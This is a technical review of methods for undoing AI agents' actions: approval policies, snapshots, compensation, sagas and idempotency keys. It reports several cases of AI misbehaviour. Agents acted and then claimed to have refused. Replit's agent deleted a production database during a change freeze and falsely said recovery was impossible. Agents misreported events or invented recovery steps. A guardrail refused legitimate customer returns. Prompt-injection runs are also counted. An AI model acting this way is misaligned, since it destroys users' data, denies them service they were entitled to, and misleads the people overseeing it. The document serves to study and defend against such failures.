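Waghmare and Sufi also tested how their classes would affect approval requests. They used 2,158 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did simulated work such as banking, travel booking and customer service. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers counted the points where different policies would have required approval, without running the agent again.

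Their session guard requests approval before any call rated R2 or higher. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because a web address can carry data to the site's owner.

| Policy | Attack actions sent for approval (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
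| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action. The session guard would have asked for approval in all 29, 11 more than under a simple rule to ask before every write. But this advantage disappears when reading a web page counts as ordinary reading, so it comes from treating web pages as a possible leak. A simpler rule that treats them the same way might do as well. The replay also can't show how a person would have answered.

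In the harmless runs, the session guard would have made nine more requests than the simple rule, and about 85% of successful runs would have included at least one request. The classes remove a request only when a change qualifies as R1, and few changes in these runs seem to have qualified. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy before suitable file edits, the number of requests in the harmless runs fell by only one. A company that wants fewer requests may therefore have to make more of its agent's actions restorable first.

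### How reliable the ratings are

Sufi also reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the original ones, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and he approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

Agreement was high at the ends of the scale and low in the middle. Sufi's ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools originally rated R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated R1, R2 or R3. He agreed with one of the 31 R1 ratings and put the other 30 tools in a higher class. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the overall match rate. If the sample had reflected the full set of 536 tools, about 74% of the ratings would have matched.

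The disagreement about R1 matters most, because an agent may make R1 changes without asking. The ratings differed partly because raters made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could restore the old state, which can't be determined from a tool's name. For example, an edit to a private file with a version history may be R1, but the same edit to a public web page is not. In their own recovery tests, the researchers also found an R1 tool whose documented undo did not always restore everything. A company would therefore have to check the ratings against its own systems before letting an agent rely on them.

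### POLAR: finding a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guardrail that looks for a way to undo each change before letting the agent make it. It works as follows:

1. A person writes down in advance which tools can reverse or compensate for which others, how certain each link is and how much it would lose.
2. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these links for a sequence of undo steps and checks any conditions against the current data.
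3. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores its level of certainty, and a compensation scores certainty × (1 − loss). An irreversible action scores 0.
4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR refuses the change if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

For example, a compensation with a certainty of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 20%, it scores 0.76 and fails. POLAR never tries out the undo steps, so a passing score does not prove that they would work.

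Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small or older models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, which were the strongest models, scored lower on airline tasks with POLAR.

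POLAR's gains may have little to do with its search for an undo sequence. In one airline test, the researchers allowed only exact reversals. The airline list contained none, so POLAR refused almost every change. Its score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so a rule that simply blocked changes might have done as well.

In retail, POLAR often refused returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system. It blocked 150 returns attempted by GPT-OSS-120B, whose average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers may have legitimately asked for many of these returns. Because users may want an irreversible action, it is better to ask before taking it than to refuse.

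### Whether agents know when not to act

A company would need fewer outside checks if agents were more careful before taking actions they could not undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but refuse or ask in the other, where the researchers changed one detail, such as removing necessary information. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

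The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should not. Models released since the tests may do better.

The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on.

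In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then claimed to have refused. Liu and colleagues call this "post-hoc abstention". Someone who reads only the agent's final message would not know there was an action to undo.

In one task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out the contradiction. The cancellation could leave the traveller with no flight. A booking system can prevent this without relying on the agent's judgement by keeping the old flight until it has reserved a new one.

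## Snapshots: restoring an earlier state

As an agent runs, it changes both its working memory and the world state. Software can always cut the working memory back to an earlier step, but it needs a snapshot saved before the change to restore the world state exactly. A rollback may therefore restore only one of the two.

### Restoring one without the other

Suppose the subscription agent refunds a customer and then crashes, and the software restores its memory to a point before the refund. The agent now has no record of the refund, so it pays again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, produced this error with a simulated bank. In ten runs, the software restored an earlier checkpoint after a transfer, and all ten made a duplicate payment. None of the ten runs without a restore did. Google warns of the same problem in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools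 for building agents. A rewind removes the model's record of what it did, but developers have to restore any outside systems themselves.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the files are restored but the agent's memory is not. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes a developer tool that restores files but leaves the conversation intact. If the agent added a function at step 40 and the user restores the files from step 30, the agent still has that function in its memory and may write new code that relies on it. Keeping the conversation can also help, because it records why the attempt failed. Claude Code therefore lets users choose whether to restore the code, the conversation or both.

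### How software saves earlier states

The simplest method is to copy something before changing it. Anthropic describes how Claude Code does this:

1. Each prompt from the user creates a new checkpoint.
2. Before one of the agent's editing tools changes a file, Claude Code saves a copy.
3. If the user rewinds to a checkpoint, Claude Code puts the saved contents back and deletes any files its editing tools have created since.

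Claude Code keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. It does not track changes made by shell commands, and it usually misses edits by subagents and other programs. As in the PocketOS deletion, the protection covers one way of performing an operation but not another.

A script can save the earlier state of business records in a similar way. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical database updates to fixed scripts instead of the agent. Such a script can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact steps to restore it. For the subscription job, this file would list the 200 old billing records.

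Version control systems such as Git let people return to any version of a project that they or an agent committed (saved to its history). But Git has several gaps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It covers only selected files in one project, and developers often exclude large files and those containing secrets. It cannot restore uncommitted work. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

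Copying a large database before every change would take too much time and space. Copy-on-write storage copies only the parts that change. Suppose a database has 1,000 blocks of data. At first, a snapshot is a list of where those blocks are. When the agent changes three blocks, the storage system writes the new versions elsewhere and keeps the old ones. The database and its snapshot then take up 1,003 blocks instead of 2,000. To restore the snapshot, the system goes back to the old list.

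The database company Neon uses this method for apps on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history, so older states can't be restored. Some filesystems, including ZFS and Btrfs, also offer snapshots, but these don't separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, so restoring a whole filesystem can also discard the user's own work.

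An agent can also edit an isolated copy while the original stays unchanged. A person or an automatic test then compares the two, and the software merges the changes if they pass or discards the copy if they fail. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew that he had set up a simple version for a cleaning company whose agent updated job records. New records first go into a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake if the software finds signs of duplication or overwriting.

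Like a sandbox, an isolated copy does not confine the effects of actions in outside services, such as charging a card. The original may also change while the agent is working, which makes it harder to merge the copy back.

None of these methods replaces a backup. A copy-on-write snapshot shares its unchanged blocks with the live data, so a disk failure can destroy both. At PocketOS, the backups were stored with the production data, and one token could delete both. Backups need separate storage in case the original is lost, and separate credentials so that an agent with access to the original can't delete them too. A company can, for example, let its systems add new backups but not delete or overwrite old ones. Even then, restoring last night's backup loses any changes made since.

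### Later changes

People often keep working after an agent makes a mistake, so restoring the old state can erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a private text file:

- Restoring the whole file replaces it with the saved copy.
- A guarded restore does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then tries to reverse only the agent's edit.

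| Later change by someone else | Whole file | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

The four versions of the file differed in their characters and line endings, but all gave the same results. In a fourth situation, the software could not save a copy and so withheld the agent's edit, which brings the total to 48 observations. Because the software follows fixed rules, these observations show how each method behaves, but not how often people edit the same line in practice.

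A merge can also succeed technically and still leave an error. If the agent writes a wrong price in one paragraph and a colleague uses it to calculate a total in another, the merge removes the price but keeps the wrong total.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, in 16 situations with two text samples each. Undoing worked in the ordinary cases but failed in some others:

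- An agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. The usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.
- An agent made a commit in the middle of a merge. The documented undo brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.
- An agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased the row.

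After the table was gone, the database looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. Recovery tests therefore also need to check whether later work survived.

SQLite's rollback command could not undo updates to existing rows because the tool had already committed them. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still contained what the agent had written, which preserved any later change to that row. The method worked even when somebody had changed another row in the meantime.

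The same condition would work for the 30 wrong billing records. If a customer had switched plans that morning, the software would leave the new plan in place and staff could correct the record by hand. In the experiments, however, every later change was finished before recovery began. In a busy system, a colleague may save a change between the check and the restoration, unless the software does both as a single step.

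### A filesystem that holds changes for review

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* give a rough idea of how often people can recover from damage to their files. Of these, 207 describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40% the harm was permanent, with a total loss in 23% and a partial loss, such as uncommitted work, in 17%. People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored, so the permanent share is probably lower in everyday use. In 42% of cases the harm reached outside the project folder, where the project's Git history usually wouldn't help.

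The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS, which combines an isolated copy with frequent snapshots:

1. The agent sees all the user's files, but when it changes one, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can inspect them and the agent can go back to them.
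4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either applies or discards them. The agent cannot apply its own changes.

Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can block access to a sensitive file and ask the user first.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. One command, meant to check the code for errors, also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the damage went ahead in ten tasks, and in the other the agent asked the user before proceeding. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal. In one of them, a script deleted the source code while preparing a program for release, and the agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as part of the process. The original files were still safe because YoloFS had not applied any changes.

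The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. In a large project, thousands of legitimate changes could hide one harmful deletion. The experiment also did not test whether users would catch the three cases the agent missed, and studies of Magentic-UI suggest that people often accept wrong results when they review finished work.

YoloFS reduced interruptions in a test of 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded in 99% of tasks with it and 98% without it. YoloFS gives several agents separate views of the same files, but it relies on other software to resolve conflicts between their changes. It also covers only files, so it could not hold back the subscription job's refunds.

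### Rolling back while keeping the lesson

If software restores both the files and the agent's memory, the agent may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by keeping a note of what the agent has learned, such as an assumption that proved false. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes the note, and the software then restores the environment and the agent's memory together. It takes earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again, which would repeat their effects.

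*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to roll back between the agent and a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions. The agent can request a rollback but cannot carry it out. The reviewer considers these requests and also checks the run at intervals, sooner if it seems to be going badly. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

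The note stores facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation. After a rollback, for example, the cupboard may still contain a thermometer, but the agent may no longer be holding it.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions that require tools. The table shows average success rates across the three:

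| Model | No recovery system | Best of five other methods | Rollback with a retained lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

Of the five other methods, running without a recovery system worked best for DeepSeek-V3. With the strongest model, a method that only reflects on failures did slightly better than the new system on the research questions.

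To separate the effects of the two parts, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 on the science experiments. It succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery system, 70.5% when it kept the lesson without rolling back, 69.4% when it rolled back without keeping the lesson, and 76.8% with both. But when reviews came at fixed intervals, the combination succeeded in 69.0%, no better than either part alone, so the gain seems to depend on well-timed reviews. The full system averaged about one rollback and ten extra model calls per task.

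Zhai and colleagues studied how far an agent should go back when the user changes the instructions partway through. Their system returns to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that the agent cannot exactly undo. In simulated tasks, this performed about as well as a full restart while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

These tests were run in controlled environments where nobody else was editing the data. In a company's live database, an agent might erase a colleague's work when it rolls back, even if it learns the right lesson from the failure.

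### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

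A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim. Replit responded by having the agent search the company's documentation to make its answers more accurate. Replit also added a guardrail, which is the stronger fix. It began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

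If the usual seven-day limit applied, a user who believed the agent's false answer and did nothing for a week would have permanently lost data that could have been restored. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that agents gave a false account of what had happened in 11% of the cases where their reaction was known, and one made up recovery steps. Users therefore need a list of available snapshots that comes directly from the storage system, and a way to restore them without the agent's help.

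They also need to know what a rollback includes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint contains the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the database. By default, however, a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore the production database separately. This default protects data added since the checkpoint, but the restored code may not match the database. If the agent has renamed a column in the development database, for example, the restored code will refer to a name that no longer exists.

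## Compensation: undoing work across several services

The subscription job changes a billing database, a payment provider, an access system and an email service. The company can take a snapshot of its own database, but it can't restore the payment provider to last night's state. If it restores only the database, the billing record shows the old plan again while the customer keeps the refund. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, leaves snapshots out of its main comparison partly because an agent can't take one of a remote payment or cloud service.

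Even if every service kept old versions, the company would have to restore them all to the same point in the job. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) note in *Tracking State Footprints* that undoing changes in a single system is well understood, but that files, databases and web services have no common way of marking such a point. When the company cannot restore something, it needs compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one.

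### Sagas

The standard way to organise compensation comes from databases. Long transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either all the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

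*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies compensation to agents. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for all earlier steps in reverse order, so a failure at *T*₃ triggers *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

The drawback of compensation is that each small step takes effect at once, so other people and programs can see the half-finished work. A stricter method, two-phase commit, avoids this by having every service confirm that it is ready before any of them makes its change permanent. But the services have to wait for one another, and one that stops responding can block the rest. A company also can't impose the method on an outside payment provider.

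### One customer, step by step

Suppose one of the 170 ordinary customers is due a $20 refund. The agent updates the billing record and issues the refund, but the access system then rejects the change to the customer's features. At that moment, the log looks like this:

| Step | Action | Status | How to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the billing record to the new plan | Completed | Write back the saved record |
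| 2 | Refund $20 | Completed, refund number 7731 | Add $20 to the next bill, citing refund 7731 |
| 3 | Change access rights | Failed | Nothing to undo, if a check confirms that the rights are unchanged |
| 4 | Send the confirmation email | Not started | No full compensation exists |

The log has to record each action along with the details needed to undo it, such as the refund number and the old billing record.

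The software first checks the customer's access rights, because they may have changed despite the error message. It then retries the change in case the fault was temporary. If that fails too, it adds $20 to the next bill, restores the old billing record and tells staff that the customer is still on the old plan. It updates the log after each compensation.

The software works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account and pays money into it, closing the account first could make the money impossible to withdraw. In this case, the refund amount depended on the new plan, so the software reverses the refund while the billing record still shows that plan.

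The email belongs last because nobody can recall it. If the agent had sent it first, the customer would have a confirmation of a change that never happened. For the same reason, the agent should probably change the access rights before issuing the refund, since the company can switch features back more easily than it can recover money. The failure would then have occurred before there was any refund to reverse.

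Even if the compensation succeeds, the customer may see a $20 refund followed by a $20 charge, with no explanation for either. If the access system will be working again in an hour, it may be better to leave the first two steps in place and finish the job later.

A compensation can itself fail, for example if the customer has closed the account and there is no next bill. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that retries a failed compensation up to three times, pausing longer each time, and then records it for a person to resolve. The person needs to know which compensations succeeded, which failed and which the software never tried. If the software crashes while compensating, it needs a way to avoid adding the $20 charge twice when it restarts. Sah and colleagues include faults during compensation in their classification but did not test them.

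Sagas also depend on small steps. A single tool call that changed the billing record, refund and access rights together could stop halfway. Sah and colleagues tested such interruptions in four workflows. Retrying alone never led to recovery. Checking the current state before retrying worked in 26% of the trials where the agent could do the task without a fault, but all the successes came from one workflow. In the other three, the agent either could not see the whole problem from the check or had no way to repair it.

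### Robust Agent Compensation

A programmer can write a saga for a fixed workflow, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe software that builds the list of compensations from what the agent has actually done. Developers can add it to an existing agent. It works as follows:

1. RAC records each tool call in a permanent log before running it, then marks the call as completed or failed.
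2. If a call fails, RAC uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the fault is temporary. If so, it retries, with pauses between attempts.
3. If retrying doesn't work, RAC asks a language model to find another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to work out the order of the completed actions. It compensates the later actions before the ones they depended on.
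5. For each action, RAC finds a compensating tool and takes the inputs from the log. To undo a flight booking, for example, it passes the booking's confirmation number to the cancellation tool.
6. RAC gives the agent a summary of what failed and what it undid, so the agent can decide what to do next.

If a compensation fails, the published algorithm stops and reports the error. In the example above, if the $20 could not be recovered, the billing record would also stay on the new plan.

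A developer can specify which tool undoes which in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find the match, and a wrong match could cause new damage. Perera and colleagues present RAC's recovery as deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules, but in most of their tests they used a language model to find the compensations.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because RAC would otherwise stop over harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen. But an email has no compensation either, so RAC would treat it as harmless and could report a complete rollback even though the customer had already read the email. Waghmare and Sufi's classification instead treats unknown tools as irreversible, which is safer but requires somebody to list the harmless tools.

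When RAC rolls back, it reverses the whole run. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would rarely help, because by then RAC has already retried and looked for alternatives. This makes sense for a trip, where a hotel booking may be useless without the flight, but less sense for a run that covers 200 unrelated customers. If the access change for customer 150 failed permanently, RAC would also try to reverse the work for the previous 149, who would already have their confirmation emails. Giving each customer a separate run avoids this.

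### Planning ahead or reacting to failures

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM plans the work and its compensations before the work starts. A language model drafts the plan and turns it into code. SagaLLM also records which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM can use this record to find the hotel and train bookings that depended on it. In principle, it could leave unrelated bookings alone, which RAC cannot do.

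Perera and colleagues compared SagaLLM and RAC with an ordinary agent built in LangGraph, a framework for developing agents. They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. In simulated customer service tasks, SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded 97–100% of the time. The ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline, 90% of retail and 45% of telecom tasks.

An agent could also succeed by handing the task to a person without leaving unwanted effects. In telecom, SagaLLM's success rate was 100%, but it completed only 2% of the tasks itself. RAC completed 99% and also avoided leaving unwanted effects, but it processed about 76% more text.

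On five harder planning tasks, SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. Perera and colleagues attribute the difference to SagaLLM planning for problems that might never occur.

They then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
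|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In another test, which simulated permanent breakdowns and removed the usual limits, SagaLLM made ten new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Frequent compensation therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. In a real booking system, each unnecessary cancellation could cost money or lose a seat.

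Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to make it run for the comparison. The results also changed with the model. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs of the flight task, while the ordinary agent succeeded in all three runs with permanent breakdowns. RAC's approach of responding to actual failures looks promising, but nine runs on three tasks are too few to establish how reliable it is.

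### STRATUS: repairs that must not make things worse

An action can run without an error and still do harm, so software that waits for an error message may never start a rollback. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services and checks the result. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth undoes failed repairs.

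STRATUS calculates a severity score for the state *s* of the cloud system:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, it undoes the commands in reverse order.

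The score may rise during a repair. In one example, an upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to the state that scored 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that no completed repair leaves the system with a higher score than it had when STRATUS found the fault, because each repair either ends with a score no higher than its starting score or returns the system to its starting state. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing is always exact, and it does not account for the original fault spreading by itself. To make exact undoing more realistic, STRATUS blocks actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

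With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults, compared with six for the next-best system. The researchers also tested what happened without some of its parts:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Retries, undoing each failed repair first | 9 of 13 |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 |
| Only one attempt | 2 of 13 |

Retrying alone helped with just one more problem, apparently because each failed repair left a worse starting point for the next. The test covered only thirteen problems, but the gap is large, and the test separates the effect of undoing from that of retrying.

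STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems in another test, ITBench, compared with a reported 9.2% for that test's own agent. In eight problems, however, it relied on restarting the failing parts, which removed the simulated fault but might not remove a real one.

The rule protects only what the score measures. In the subscription job, none of the 120 wrong calls produced an error message, so a score based on alerts and machine health would have stayed the same. The company would need to add a measure to the score, such as the number of refunds that break its policy.

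### Atomix: delaying effects until they are safe

If software delays an action's effects, it may have nothing to undo. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, sits between the agent and its tools and handles actions in three ways:

- It holds back changes such as edits to local files, and discards them if the task fails.
- It runs calls to outside services immediately if they cannot wait, and compensates for them if the task fails.
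- It blocks irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until they have explicit clearance, for example from a person.

Atomix numbers each task to decide when its changes can become permanent. For each resource, such as a file or a customer's account, it also tracks the number up to which all tasks have finished. If two agents use the same account for tasks 5 and 6, the changes from task 6 cannot become permanent until task 5 has finished. If the agents use different accounts, neither has to wait.

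The researchers tested Atomix on web browsing, desktop and customer service tasks, with 30 tasks of each kind. They made 30% of tool calls fail, although they put the usual rate at 1–10%. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Method | Web browsing | Desktop | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Restore a snapshot and retry | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
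| Compensate without retrying | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from retrying, since restoring a snapshot and trying again did almost as well on two of the three task types. Compensation alone cleans up after the earlier steps but does not complete the task.

Delaying effects made a clearer difference in a separate simulation with 1,200 planned emails. Atomix released none without clearance, while the unprotected version sent all 1,200. The version that restored snapshots sent 1,351 because it resent some emails when it retried.

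Atomix also has drawbacks. Someone has to write a compensation for each tool that needs one. If an agent hangs, other work on the same resource waits until other software ends the stalled task.

### Undoing one agent's work and keeping another's

When several agents change the same number, compensation can be safer than restoring the old value. Suppose a customer's account has a credit of $100, and one agent adds $20 and another adds $10, making $130. If the first agent's task then fails and the software restores the old balance of $100, the second agent's $10 is lost. Subtracting $20 instead gives the correct balance of $110.

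Subtracting $20 is not enough if the second agent has already used the full $120 to pay a bill, because the software then has to correct that payment too.

Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything that each task reads and writes, which they call its footprint. Each task would also pass an identifier to every service it uses. If a task failed, the software would undo what that task had written, along with any tasks that had read it, and leave everything else alone. This is still largely a proposal, and most outside services were not built for it. *DART* (2026) similarly concludes that when software has to keep later work, it needs both saved states and a rule for deciding which rollbacks are acceptable.

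In a test by Mraz and colleagues, several agents updated a program after one of them had removed a feature. When the agents worked one after another, the program still worked. When they worked in parallel, following only the planned order of tasks, they finished about 40% sooner but broke the program. After the researchers had a model add the missing dependencies to the plan, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one at a time. This shows how to prevent conflicts, but the researchers did not test how to undo them.

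Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with two to eight agents making changes at the same time. The final data were always correct with Atomix but never correct without its ordering rule, because agents then overwrote each other's changes.

STRATUS avoids such conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time, but that would be slow for 200 customers. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) recommends giving agents with unrelated tasks separate resources. In the subscription job, each agent could have its own list of customers, so no two agents would change the same account. The agents would still share some limits, such as a cap on the total refunded in one night.

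### Repeated actions after a retry or restart

An agent that crashes and resumes from a state saved before a payment may pay again, as the duplicate bank transfers in the ACRFence experiment showed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, people can also exploit careless restores.

A lost reply can cause the same problem without a crash. Sah and colleagues give the example of an agent that charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The charge succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again and the customer pays twice.

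They tested this fault in 12 workflows with two small models. The software retried after any error, up to three times, and repeated an action in 512 of 960 trials (53%). Two newer models had similar rates, 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2. A log on the agent's side barely helped, because it could not show whether the remote service had acted.

Agents can check whether an action succeeded before they retry it, and the best models usually do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 simulated runs. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it only 0.5% of the time. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it 56% of the time, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first one arrived.

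Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose a refund request times out. It may be lost, or it may arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. To guarantee that a lost request is still refunded within time *T*, the agent must send a second request within that time. If a completed refund takes time λ to show up in a check, then whenever δ > *T* + λ, the agent also sends the second request when the first is only delayed, and the customer gets two refunds.

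Waiting works if the delay is short and predictable. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs.

The more reliable solution is to attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. The service stores the key and, if it receives the same request again, returns the original result without repeating the action. In Li's simulation, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, the service rejects a reused key if the details of the request have changed. If an agent refunds $20, then resumes and tries to refund $25 with the same key, it gets an error and the customer does not get a second refund.

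The key helps only if the service recognises it. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, only three of the 12 workflows used a service that did. Those three had no repeated actions, but the overall rate was still 45%. When the researchers then ran the two newer models with every service recognising keys, repeated actions disappeared and the share of successful recoveries rose from 33% to 97%.

Li found a similar effect. When every service that needed keys accepted them, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining cases occurred because the agent left the key out of its first request or changed it when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1". Li suggests having the software around the agent choose one key for each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

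Sah and colleagues build the key from the task, the tool and the details of the call, so the software can reproduce it after a restart. But two legitimate $20 refunds to the same customer in one task would get the same key, and the service would issue only one. The subscription company could instead use a key that names the customer, the plan change and the step. It should save the key before sending the request. After a crash, the software would find the unfinished refund in the log and send it again with the same key.

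The service's record of keys also has to survive a crash. Atomix's prototype keeps its own record in temporary memory, so it may repeat an action after restarting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends running multi-step work in a durable workflow engine, software that saves progress so a run can continue after a failure. Mraz and colleagues suggest also saving the model's outputs and the tools' responses. A resumed run could then reuse them up to the point of failure, instead of having the agent make those decisions again and perhaps choose differently.

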